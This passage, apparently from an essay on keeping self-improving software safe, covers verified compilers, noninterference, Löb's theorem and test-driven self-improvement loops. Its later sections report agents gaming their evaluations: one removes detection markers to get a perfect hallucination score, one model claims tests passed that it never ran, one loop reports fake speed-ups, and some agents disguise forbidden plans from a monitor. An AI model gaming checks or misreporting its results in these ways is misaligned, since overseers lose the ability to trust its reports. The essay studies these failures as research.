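That isn't enough either. Chlipala describes two situations in which the employee gets the same list after the same delay, but the server writes to memory on a different schedule in each. A spy who rents space on the same cloud machine could watch for the difference. Such indirect leaks are called side channels. *Provably secure compilation of side-channel countermeasures* (Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte, 2018) also lists light, heat, sound and power consumption. A specification can protect against only the side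 channels its writers include. Sun and colleagues, for example, left timing out of their model.

Cryptographers have a practical way to handle several of these channels at once, called constant-time programming. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) explains that it uses a record of every memory address the program reads or writes and of which way the program goes at every branch. If the public inputs stay the same, this record must stay the same too, whatever the secrets are. Despite the name, the method doesn't involve measuring time.

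Conoly and colleagues give the example of a login program, which the rule would exclude if taken literally. The program asks for a username and a password and branches on whether the password is right, so its record depends on a secret. They therefore allow the record to depend on the username and on whether the attempt succeeded, but on nothing else about the password, an exception that required someone to judge that this much leakage was acceptable.

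### Choosing once from a menu

Refinement preserves a stricter form of noninterference. In *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security*, Zdancewic and Myers require a system to appear deterministic to outsiders, meaning that two runs that look the same at the start must continue to look the same. Only a pair of runs that look the same at first and different later can violate this. Refinement only removes runs, so it can't create such a pair, and every refinement of a secure system is secure.

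The tightest rule for the email server, oldest first, meets this requirement but rules out the faster server. As a compromise, Chlipala proposes that people draw up a menu of deterministic behaviours, each of which they know to be safe, and that the system choose exactly one. The system then "gets to surprise us exactly once", in Chlipala's words. The email server's menu might include oldest first, newest first and alphabetical by sender. The server can choose the fastest, but it must then use that order whatever is in the boss's inbox.

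The difference is when the server chooses. Under the middle rule, it picks an order after seeing the employee's mailbox L and the secrets H. Under the menu rule, it must pick a function f before it sees them, and its answer must be f(L) for every L and H. Conoly and colleagues point out that if the server could pick f after seeing the secret, f could be the function that always returns that secret.

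The same idea applies outside secrecy. Driving on either side of the road is safe if everyone uses the same side, but not if each driver chooses a side every morning. Chlipala imagines a menu of designs for future factories that all respect human rights but otherwise differ a great deal. He calls the menu the closest thing he has so far to a reusable principle for alignment.

Conoly and colleagues have applied a version of it to a compiler for a C-like language. The language lets the compiler choose where in memory to put temporary data, and a program usually leaks those addresses when it uses them. Under their rule, the compiler's choice may depend only on information that the program has already leaked. They proved that the existing compiler already obeyed this rule and used that result to prove that several cryptographic routines don't leak their secrets.

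The rule reduces some flexibility. In its stricter form, it can stop a compiler from moving a free choice later in the program, where the choice might depend on something it shouldn't. The loop can keep more freedom where outsiders can't see the result. In the SQL essay, Chlipala gives the example of the component that assigns memory addresses, which can adopt any new method as long as the rest of the program never reveals which addresses were chosen.

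### Who certifies the menu?

A realistic menu has too many items for anyone to inspect one by one. Ten messages can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and an ordering rule has to choose an order for every possible mailbox, so the number of rules is vastly larger. People have to describe the menu by a property its items share and prove that any item with that property is safe. For the order of messages, the description could be "any function of the employee's own mailbox".

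*Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves* (Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues, 2024) does this for a processor that runs programs belonging to people who don't trust one another. Its specification describes an imaginary arrangement in which each program has its own machine, and the machines communicate only through listed channels. A designer can freely choose many details of these machines, including much of their timing. Each set of choices defines one deterministic machine, and the real processor is secure if it would look exactly the same from outside as at least one machine defined this way.

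An auditor has to read the description but not the contents of the blanks. Because the description lists what programs may share and forbids everything else, it also rules out leaks through shared parts of the processor that nobody has discovered yet. It doesn't cover physical side channels or availability, so a processor that kept its users waiting forever could still pass.

The auditor's job is difficult even when the menu is small and technical. In their first attempt, Conoly and colleagues forgot to add the compiler's choices to the record of leaked information, so they accidentally specified that two consecutive memory allocations with no leak between them would always get the same address. They noticed the mistake, but they were specialists working on one feature of a small language. AI agents could produce specifications and proofs much faster than people can read them. F*'s *Agentic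 Proof-Oriented Programming*, a guide to writing verified programs with AI agents, says someone still has to check carefully that the proof establishes what people intended.

The people who vouch for a menu can define secrecy in one line, as noninterference. They have no comparable definition of "respects human rights", because human aims are much harder to state precisely.

### When circumstances change

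A deterministic behaviour doesn't have to be rigid. The email server's rule could be to list messages oldest first if the employee has a thousand or fewer, and newest first otherwise. The server still makes only one choice, and the employee's mailbox determines the rest. The founders can write similar rules for any change they foresee.

Other changes may make the original choice a poor one. New disks might make oldest-first ordering very slow, and the server would then have to accept the delay or choose again. In an ecosystem that keeps improving itself, each new version involves a new choice, so "exactly once" becomes once per version. If an agent that can see the boss's inbox picks one of six ordering rules every day, an employee with three messages could learn the answers to 730 yes-or-no questions in a year, even though the specification would allow every version.

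The choice of version therefore must not depend on secrets either. An agent would naturally time the candidates on real mail, and the timings might depend on what the boss has received. Timing them on invented mail would be safer.

Switching between two safe behaviours can also be dangerous. If a country changes from driving on the left to driving on the right, the worst moment is when some drivers have switched and others haven't. A specification would miss this danger if it covered each version separately instead of covering whole runs, including the changeovers.

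New hardware can make a proven program unsafe even if nobody changes the program. The proofs by Conoly and colleagues cover programs only down to their machine code, and they assume that certain instructions reveal nothing about the numbers they work on. *Constant-Time Wasmtime, for Real This Time* (2023) gives the example of an instruction that multiplies two 64-bit numbers. A processor might take slightly longer for a few pairs of numbers, and with 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, testing could not rule this out. Some ARM processors have a setting that guarantees the timing of certain instructions, and a proof can rely on that guarantee. If the factory bought processors without this setting, its email server would still match an item on the menu, but the proof that the item was safe would no longer apply.

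*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the remaining risk comes from side channels and from differences between the world and the specification, so it treats verification as one of several layers of defence. The factory could add another layer by testing each new processor model for leaks before installing it.

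## Can proofs keep the system safe through many rounds of change?

A proof can guarantee that a property holds through any number of rounds if every version must produce a successor that also has the property. Compilers are the clearest example because a compiler can translate its own source code, and correct translation is unusually easy to define. Chlipala therefore uses a self-compiling compiler as a small model of recursive self-improvement that researchers can study with little risk.

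### The induction

Call a compiler correct if, for every program p, any translation it produces behaves the same way as p. Let s be the compiler's source code and C₀ its first running version. Before the process starts, people prove two facts:

1. C₀ is correct.
2. Any program that behaves the same way as s is a correct compiler.

In the first round, C₀ compiles s to produce C₁. Since C₀ is correct, C₁ behaves the same way as s, so by the second fact C₁ is also a correct compiler. C₁ then compiles s to produce C₂, which is correct for the same reason. In general, if Cₙ is correct, so is Cₙ₊₁. By mathematical induction, every later version is correct, and no round needs a new proof.

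The versions can still differ, because a program has many correct translations. A compiler that searches for fast ones may find a faster translation of itself each time.

The induction preserves only the properties included in the definition of "correct". This definition leaves out speed and side channels, so a later version could be slower or leak secrets and still count as correct. A compiler that rejects every program also meets the definition.

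The second fact is about s, so if someone adds a new optimisation and produces different source code, s′, the fact has to be proved again for s′. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that changing the mechanism of improvement may invalidate earlier verification. Recompiling the same source avoids this problem, but most of the gains in a self-improving ecosystem would come from new source code. The chain then holds only if each new version has its own proof.

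### How CakeML compiled itself

The first fact is harder to establish than it looks, because people usually prove things about source code, which then has to be translated into C₀. If an ordinary compiler does the translation, its bugs may introduce errors into C₀.

In *CakeML* (2014), Kumar, Myreen and colleagues solved this problem for a compiler whose language, also named CakeML, covers a large part of the programming language Standard ML. To their knowledge, it was the first verified compiler to compile itself. They ran the compilation inside the proof assistant HOL4, a program that helps people write proofs and checks each step.

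Kumar (2016), in *Self-compilation and self-verification*, explains the method as a combination of three theorems:

1. The researchers define the compiler as a mathematical function and prove that its output always behaves like its input.
2. A tool translates this function into CakeML source code and proves that the source code computes the function. The core of the compiler comes to 247 declarations.
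3. HOL4 works out what the function returns when its input is that source code, by applying the function's defining equations one at a time. The result is a theorem that contains a long list of low-level instructions.

The first theorem shows that these instructions behave like the source code, and the second shows that the source code computes the compiler function. The instructions are therefore a correct compiler, produced without using another compiler. A further verified step turns them into machine code.

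Tan, Myreen and colleagues (2019) did the same in *The verified CakeML compiler backend*, with a newer compiler that passes programs through 12 intermediate languages. According to the CakeML project's website, the current compiler produces machine code for six kinds of processor.

CakeML's developers wanted trust more than speed. In the 2014 tests, a Fibonacci program ran 2.2 times as fast in CakeML as in an OCaml interpreter, while compiled OCaml was 7.9 times as fast as the interpreter. CakeML was slower than the interpreter on the other three benchmarks. The compiler compiled itself to produce a trustworthy machine-code version, and the process did not search for a better one.

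CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, can't compile itself because it compiles C and is mostly written in the language of Rocq, a proof assistant formerly named Coq. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) explains that Rocq converts this code to OCaml, which an ordinary OCaml compiler then turns into a running program. CompCert's theorem covers the programs it compiles but not these steps.

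The theorem is still valuable. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control system for nuclear plants that relies on CompCert. It also cites tests on randomly generated C programs in which CompCert had a bug rate orders of magnitude lower than usual compilers.

### A back door that appears in no source code

Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, describes how a compiler can pass on a change that nobody can find by reading source code. An attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a back door whenever it compiles a certain program, and adds the same alteration whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker then restores the original source code. All the source code is now clean, but every new compiler inherits the alteration from the one that compiled it.

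If each generation of programs in an ecosystem builds the next, a fault could be passed on in the same way, with or without an attacker. Inspectors could miss the fault even if they read every line of source code.

CakeML's theorem is about a particular list of machine instructions. If an altered compiler had added a back door, the instructions would be different and the theorem would not apply to them. Kumar also points out that an attacker would have no compiler to alter, because HOL4 compiles by logical steps. The attacker would have to alter HOL4 instead, perhaps to make it substitute other machine code when someone exports the result. Kumar recommends checking the proof with an independent prover, although exporting such large proofs would take better tools.

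CompCert has less protection. An altered OCaml compiler could put a back door into CompCert itself, and the proof would still pass every check.

### What people still have to trust

A proof's "trusted computing base" is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. It includes the proof checker, the logic, the model of the hardware and the wording of the theorem.

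HOL4's proof-checking code is only about 1,000 lines long. For Rocq, Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year. One bug, involving types with more than 255 cases, made it possible to prove a false statement, from which every other statement follows. Monniaux and Boulmé think it highly unlikely that such a bug has accidentally invalidated CompCert's proof, and they assume that CompCert's developers would not exploit one on purpose. That assumption would be much weaker in an ecosystem that rewards agents for getting proofs accepted, because agents searching widely for proofs might well find a flaw in the checker.

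Verifying the checker gives only limited assurance. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) points out that someone may be able to use a bug in a prover to prove that the prover has no bug. It proposes making the checker small enough for people to inspect. CakeML doesn't solve this problem. *Metamath Zero* (2019) notes that HOL4 checks CakeML's proof, but CakeML can't compile HOL4 because it supports too little of its parent language.

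A checker can also work perfectly but apply a logic that contains a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so a proof that such a logic is sound needs an extra assumption. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) describes a verification of the logic HOL inside HOL that adds the existence of an extremely large type as an axiom. Few mathematicians would worry about this axiom, but anyone who relies on the verification has to trust it too.

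The hardware model in the original CakeML work covers only some of a processor's instructions and treats memory as one flat block, although real operating systems rearrange it. A 30-line C program, compiled with an ordinary compiler, loads the verified code. Errors do occur in the software around verified code. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a buffer overflow, a common security flaw, in the supporting software of Lean, the proof assistant in which a verified compression program ran.

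Errors in the wording of a theorem can be even harder to notice. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rewrite CompCert in Lean in *CompCert4Lean*. After the agents had translated the definitions and theorem statements, a review found that 1,091 of the statements had become "True". The code had already passed its automatic builds, and a proof checker would have accepted a proof of every one of these statements because "True" is trivial to prove.

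A later error in the same project made a statement too strong instead of too weak. A theorem about floating-point numbers lost two assumptions in translation, which made it false. The agents could not prove it and eventually found a counterexample. Writing proofs tends to expose statements that are too strong, because nobody can finish the proof, but it does not expose statements that are too weak, which are the dangerous ones in a safety specification.

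### The Gödel machine

A self-improving system could try to prove that a change is beneficial as well as correct. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a proof searcher. Its objective is the total reward it can expect from the present time t to the end of its life T:

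u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each step and E is the average over the machine's uncertainty about its environment. The machine also has axioms that describe its hardware, its starting code, the costs and rewards, and the environment. The searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives a higher u than carrying on unchanged. When it finds both, the machine switches to the new program.

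If the machine does not switch, it keeps searching for other rewrites. A proof that switching now is better therefore implies that waiting for a later rewrite is not worth it. Schmidhuber concludes that each switch is the best available, given the axioms, the machine's resources and the way it began searching.

A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove beneficial, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it lacks time. This rules out much of what an engineer would try. The machine might prove from axioms about its hardware that a new multiplication routine saves time. But to prove that a new product line will raise a factory's income over twenty years, it would need axioms about customers and suppliers that nobody knows how to write. For reasons like these, the Gödel machine has remained mainly theoretical, and the later Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes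 instead of proving them beneficial.

Chlipala requires much less. As in CryptOpt, the proof only has to show that the changed system meets the specification, so it rules out violations but can still let through unhelpful changes.

### Löb's theorem

Suppose an agent at the first factory wants to build a manager for the second. Both reason in the same formal theory T and act only on proofs. The manager will run a process only if it finds a proof in T of φ, "if this process runs, nothing toxic leaks". The agent wants to prove in advance that the manager is safe.

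The agent can read the manager's code and prove that the manager runs a process only if T proves φ. It still has to get from "T proves φ" to φ itself. If □φ stands for "T proves φ", the missing step is

□φ → φ.

This looks harmless, since T is the theory the agent itself uses. But the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that, for any theory T with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs,

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

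Löb's theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to T as an axiom. The larger theory then proves that T doesn't prove φ. But T doesn't prove φ exactly when the larger theory is consistent, so the larger theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. The larger theory is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

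The agent can thus supply the missing step for a process only if T already proves that process safe. It would have to examine every process the manager might run, which would leave little point in building a manager that can reason for itself. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A Gödel machine faces the same problem when it evaluates a new proof searcher, because the new searcher's value depends on rewrites that it will later accept based on proofs.

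The manager may be perfectly safe. The obstacle is only that the first agent can't prove it.

To get around this problem, the first agent could use a stronger theory that proves T sound. The manager would then have to use the weaker theory, and its successor would need one weaker still, so a sequence of fifty theories would run out after fifty generations. Another option is to weaken arithmetic. The logician Dan Willard's self-justifying axiom systems can prove their own consistency, but they can't prove some ordinary facts, such as that any two numbers have a product.

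Simply allowing agents to trust themselves causes a different problem, which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares describe in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014). Suppose an agent has to press a button eventually, on any day. On Monday it reasons that its Tuesday self will act only after proving that the button will eventually be pressed. Because it trusts that proof, it concludes that it can safely leave the button alone on Monday. It reasons the same way every day after that, so it never presses the button.

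### One proof system for good

When a reader raised the Löbian obstacle, Chlipala replied that people can choose one formal proof system at the start and keep it for good. Each new artefact then comes with a proof in that system, or at least a proof that such a proof exists. No later generation has to replace the system or prove it consistent.

This works because a checker examines the proof for each new program before the manager puts it into service, so nobody has to vouch for the manager's future reasoning. The agents can prove in T that every program in service has a proof in T that it meets the specification. Löb's theorem stops them from concluding in T that every program therefore meets the specification. The founders can draw that conclusion because they decided at the start that T was trustworthy.

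The agents can also improve the checker under this arrangement. To install a faster one, they only have to prove that it accepts nothing the old one would reject. This is an ordinary statement about two programs, and proving it doesn't require proving that either checker is correct.

Accepting a proof that a proof exists could save a lot of work, since a short argument can show that a very long proof exists. But the checker would need an extra rule that treats φ as proved whenever T proves □φ. This rule is safe as long as T never proves that a proof exists when there isn't one, so people would have to trust T on that point as well.

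Chlipala's reply is convincing for compilers, schedulers and other programs whose whole job a theorem can cover in advance, but it is less complete for agents that make decisions. If the manager has one second to choose which valve to close, it probably has no time to find a proof and send it to a checker. Unless someone has already proved that its valve controller works in every situation the specification covers, the manager acts without a proof.

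Planning raises a similar difficulty. Before the first agent spends heavily on the second factory, it may need assurance that the manager will keep finding good processes for decades. The checker can't guarantee this, because it can only stop the manager from using bad processes.

A fixed system also rules out any improvement whose safety can be proved only in a stronger logic. This loss is probably small, because the proofs that software needs rarely come near the limits of a modern proof assistant's logic. The bigger practical problem used to be that people had to write all the proofs.

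### AI-written proofs in 2026

In 2026, AI agents made much weaker the objection that proofs take too much human effort. The first verified version of CompCert took about three person-years of work, and if every new program in an ecosystem needed that much human effort, the ecosystem would hardly improve.

In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) used the coding agent Claude Code to prove one stage of a compiler correct. Human experts had earlier spent several months writing a 5,300-line proof for a closely related stage. With that proof as a template and some human guidance, the agent wrote a 7,800-line proof in about 96 hours. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that ten agents built a small verified language with five proved optimisations in a weekend, and that de Moura wrote none of it himself.

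*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026) describes a whole verified compiler, down to assembly code, that an agent had produced by May. The agent's human supervisor did not read the verified code, because the proofs made that unnecessary.

CompCert4Lean is the largest of these projects. One expert directed many agents at once, and in about six weeks they rebuilt a compiler core that is 149,038 lines long in Rocq. They completed all 4,908 proofs on their list. The expert sent 1,071 substantive messages, of which only three gave technical direction. The rest mostly assigned work or asked about progress.

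Reviewing and repairing the definitions and statements used about 59 percent of the recorded tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), while the proofs used about 27 percent. Wang and colleagues think in retrospect that they could have stopped reviewing sooner, but the token counts still show that the difficulty has moved from the proofs to the definitions and statements.

They then ran something close to Chlipala's loop. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6-astra 24 hours of working time to make the compiler produce faster programs, provided that the main correctness theorem still held. The model invented three new optimisations and proved them correct without human help. On 29 test programs, the compiled code ran in 11.7 percent less time than code from the original CompCert. The model achieved a 2.3 percent reduction when it had the same time to improve the Rocq version.

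GCC, an ordinary compiler, still produced the fastest code, which ran in about 20 percent less time than CompCert's. The new compiler also took twice as long as CompCert to compile a program, as the Lean version had from the start. Wang and colleagues tuned the compiler and measured its performance on the same programs, so the gain on other programs may be smaller.

The same approach works beyond compilers. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents look for a faster version of an existing program and a proof that the two are equivalent. They may replace the algorithm entirely, because the old program serves as the specification. Large companies also verify code they use in production. Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt, says, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it" (quoted in Lean, 2026).

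AI has gone further in mathematics. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts in October 2026, many with proofs that a computer can check. One proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and includes a Lean version of the proof. An agent that can do this can probably also write the proof for a new scheduler.

Software is also harder to specify. A famous conjecture often fits on one line, and mathematicians have usually agreed for decades on what it means. A compiler's specification includes a description of everything its language can do. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes an attempt to write such a description for Solidity, a language for programs on blockchains. Paradigm expects that many differences between its description and the real language remain undetected, and it awards points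 to people who find them.

### Chlipala's challenge

Chlipala challenges researchers to combine these pieces by building a verified compiler that compiles itself while searching in parallel for better code. He also asks for a proof of every requirement that turns out to matter, including ones such as secrecy.

He chose compilers partly because better ones are worth a lot of money. Compilers produce the code that runs AI models, so faster code means fewer data centres, and a compiler bug could make a deployed model misbehave in any way. He also wants search, because engineers rarely find the best design directly, and parallelism, because single processors no longer get much faster, but earlier verified compilers have little search or parallelism.

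| System | Compiles itself | Searches widely for better code | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CakeML | Yes | No | The compiler's own machine code |
| CompCert | No | No | Translation from C to assembly |
| CompCert4Lean | No | Agents search for better versions of the compiler | Translation from C to assembly |
| CryptOpt | No | Yes | Each finished program |

CompCert4Lean may be closer to compiling itself than the table suggests. Lean translates its programs into C, which an ordinary C compiler then compiles. In principle, CompCert4Lean could replace that compiler and compile its own code, if it can handle the kind of C that Lean generates. There would still be no proof for the translation from Lean to C or for Lean's supporting software.

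Adding search need not make it much harder to prove that a translation is correct, because a verified checker can confirm the result, as in CryptOpt. CompCert already uses such a checker for one step, in which an unverified program decides which values to keep in the processor's fastest memory.

Parallelism makes secrecy harder. Suppose the compiler takes the best program its processors have found after a minute. What they find depends on how busy they are, which may depend on another customer's confidential code, so the choice of program could reveal something about that code. The compiler would always make the same choice if it instead examined a fixed list of candidates, however long that took, and chose among them by a fixed rule. But it would then have to wait for its slowest processor, and the length of the wait could also reveal something about that code.

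The research organisation Basis tried a smaller version of the problem in a case study on generating a verified compiler with AI. Its author told Chlipala that the task seemed beyond the models of the time. Chlipala replied that several days would be far too long to generate a compiler anyway, even a fully verified one. He expects machine learning to play a supporting role at best, and he wants to replace proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq with something better suited to AI.

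The CompCert4Lean results count against the first of these expectations, since a language model found the optimisations and wrote the proofs, but they give some support to his complaint about speed. GPT-6-astra completed 106 versions of the compiler with all their proofs in 24 hours, while a single CryptOpt run tries 200,000 changes. An ecosystem that had to prove every candidate from scratch could explore very few.

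## What happens when tests take the place of proofs?

Researchers can test many changes that they cannot prove beneficial. An extra search tool, for example, may help a coding agent or confuse it, and nobody can tell which without trying it. Most self-improving systems built since 2025 therefore run each new version on a fixed set of tasks and use its score to decide what to do with it. People still set the goal in advance, but it is an objective, like speed in the sorting example, and the specification is very short.

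### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known of these systems, a version of the Gödel machine that relies on test results instead of proofs.

It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and the Python code that gives the model its instructions and tools. At first there are two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files.

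In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent reads logs of its test results, proposes a feature that might have helped, and writes that feature into its own code to make a new agent. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks. It enters the archive with its score if it runs and can still edit code.

The specification requires only that an agent be able to edit code. The system discards agents that can't, because they can't produce successors. Any other agent can enter the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system tends to choose parents that have high scores and few working children, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance of being chosen.

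Like CryptOpt's 20 starting points, the archive makes the search less likely to get stuck. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

The agents could rewrite their tools, their instructions and their approach to tasks, but they could not retrain the language model or change the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues fixed these parts mainly to save computing power, though they also suggest that an unmodifiable part could one day evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. Other researchers have fixed less of the system. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes systems such as Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making changes can also be changed.

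### Fifty percent on SWE-bench

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds over about two weeks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. The share of bugs that the best agent could fix rose from 20 to 50 percent. Among other things, the agents gave themselves a tool for editing part of a file, and they learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best.

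The final agent did about as well as the best human-designed open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. Its score is no longer impressive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that models have since come close to 100 percent on SWE-bench.

Two comparison runs, which both did worse than the full system, show where the gains came from. In one, only the original agent did the rewriting, even after it had produced improved agents. Scores rose early and then levelled off. In the other, the system had no archive and always modified its latest version, so one bad change made later progress harder.

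The first comparison matters most for recursive self-improvement because it suggests that better agents were also better at making agents. Wen (2026) warns in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that repeated optimisation alone does not establish this. Wen finds that some systems have, in limited settings, improved how they produce later updates, but that no study has yet shown reliably accelerating improvement.

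Zhang and colleagues also tested the agents in conditions they had not evolved for. The second benchmark, Polyglot, consists of programming tasks in several languages.

| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with the original model | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
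| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

A narrow, fixed goal thus produced some improvements that were useful for other purposes. The third row is the most striking. In the starting agent's code, a newer model did no better than the old one, but in the evolved agent's code it did three times as well. The gain in the last row is much smaller.

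Choosing agents by test score, unlike choosing them by proof, also makes the winner look better than it is, because picking the highest of many scores favours lucky agents. The best agent evolved on Polyglot solved 38 percent of the 50 tasks used to select it, but 30.7 percent of the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14 percent on both. With only 50 tasks, luck can easily shift a score by seven points.

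### A perfect score for hiding the evidence

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the system a different objective, which was to fix a problem that appeared in long sessions. The language model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never run. It once reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To measure the problem, the researchers had the agent's code put special markers around the record of every real tool use. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool. A checking program hidden from the agents looked for these imitations and gave each agent a score of up to 2.

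One agent honestly scored 1.67 out of 2. Its ancestors had learned to detect invented tool output and had tried fixes such as deleting it. Another agent scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, by removing the markers its instructions told it to leave alone. The checking program then found no imitations, but the model could still invent results.

Any process that selects by score alone would prefer the second agent. Zhang and colleagues found that hiding the checking program made gaming less common, but this was not enough, because the agent could still change the evidence the program relied on. CryptOpt's equivalence checker doesn't have this weakness, because it examines the program being checked rather than a record that program produces of its own behaviour.

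The researchers found no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents. However, they warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, the loop could worsen misalignment over successive generations.

### Weco's AIDE²

In July 2026, the startup Weco reported a similar experiment on AIDE, an agent that does machine-learning research by writing many candidate programs, testing them and refining the promising ones. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, describes AIDE² as an outer loop that rewrites AIDE and selects improvements under a fixed evaluation budget.

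The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner ones on Gemini 3 Flash, according to the website Noqta. Gemini 3 Flash is a smaller model, but it matched larger ones on these tasks and allowed far more trials for the same money. Over eight days, the outer agent made 100 attempts to improve AIDE. The system rejected about 90 percent of them because they didn't beat the best version so far, and it found seven versions, each better than the last. On benchmarks that the loop had not used, the strongest versions beat the one that Weco's engineers had worked on for two years.

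The Chinese blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, points out that Weco claims only "Level 1" self-improvement and has not demonstrated Levels 2 and 3. People still set the goals, the tests and the budgets. A strongly recursive loop would also need the outer agent to get better at rewriting the inner agent as the inner agent gets better at machine learning, and that doesn't happen automatically.

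AIDE² gamed its measures too, by producing speed-ups that were not real. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 concludes that hidden tests and private scoring prevent cheating better than instructions do. Weco's chief executive, Zhengyao Jiang, gave an example in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026). In one automated research run, a loosely designed interface leaked test data to the agent in 13 different ways. With a strict interface, gaming fell to zero.

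The strict interface worked like a small specification. It left the agent free to search but kept the test data out of reach, so the agent's intentions no longer mattered much. Jiang expects engineers to spend more time designing interfaces and evaluations, which is close to Chlipala's view that people do their part before the search begins. But a figure of zero depends on Weco having recognised every kind of gaming, and showing that the interface allowed none would take a different kind of evidence.

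### Ten failures that researchers could measure

Good behaviour is harder to score than bug fixes, but some kinds of bad behaviour have public benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten such behaviours in small open models. The ten included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

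Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitoring model then checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying the behaviour of a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents posted their results on a shared forum and built on one another's work.

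A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. If training raised a model's result from 40 to 70 out of 100, the method had closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores. This mean is zero if any score is zero, so an agent couldn't ignore one benchmark and make up for it on another.

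For each failure, the researchers kept one more benchmark secret from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark in all ten cases, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. On the benchmarks that the agents could optimise, they closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic. The improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised only one benchmark.

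Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans addressed. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Every method also had to preserve the model's general abilities. This was the closest thing in the study to a specification, and the test for it was loose. The model's ability to follow instructions fell under all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points under five of them. All ten still passed, because the tests were too small to distinguish such drops from chance. Chen and colleagues write that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that ability is unchanged. If a loop compared each new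 version only with the one before, the model could lose about as much ability again in the next round.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, the agent reran the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a winning method. But the agents made little effort to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues expect that a model that optimized harder for high scores might tamper with the scoring.

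Another experiment came closer to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. On an automated audit covering all ten failures, the best version it produced scored 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, so the result is weaker evidence about behaviour that the audit doesn't cover.

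### Research proposals that nobody can score

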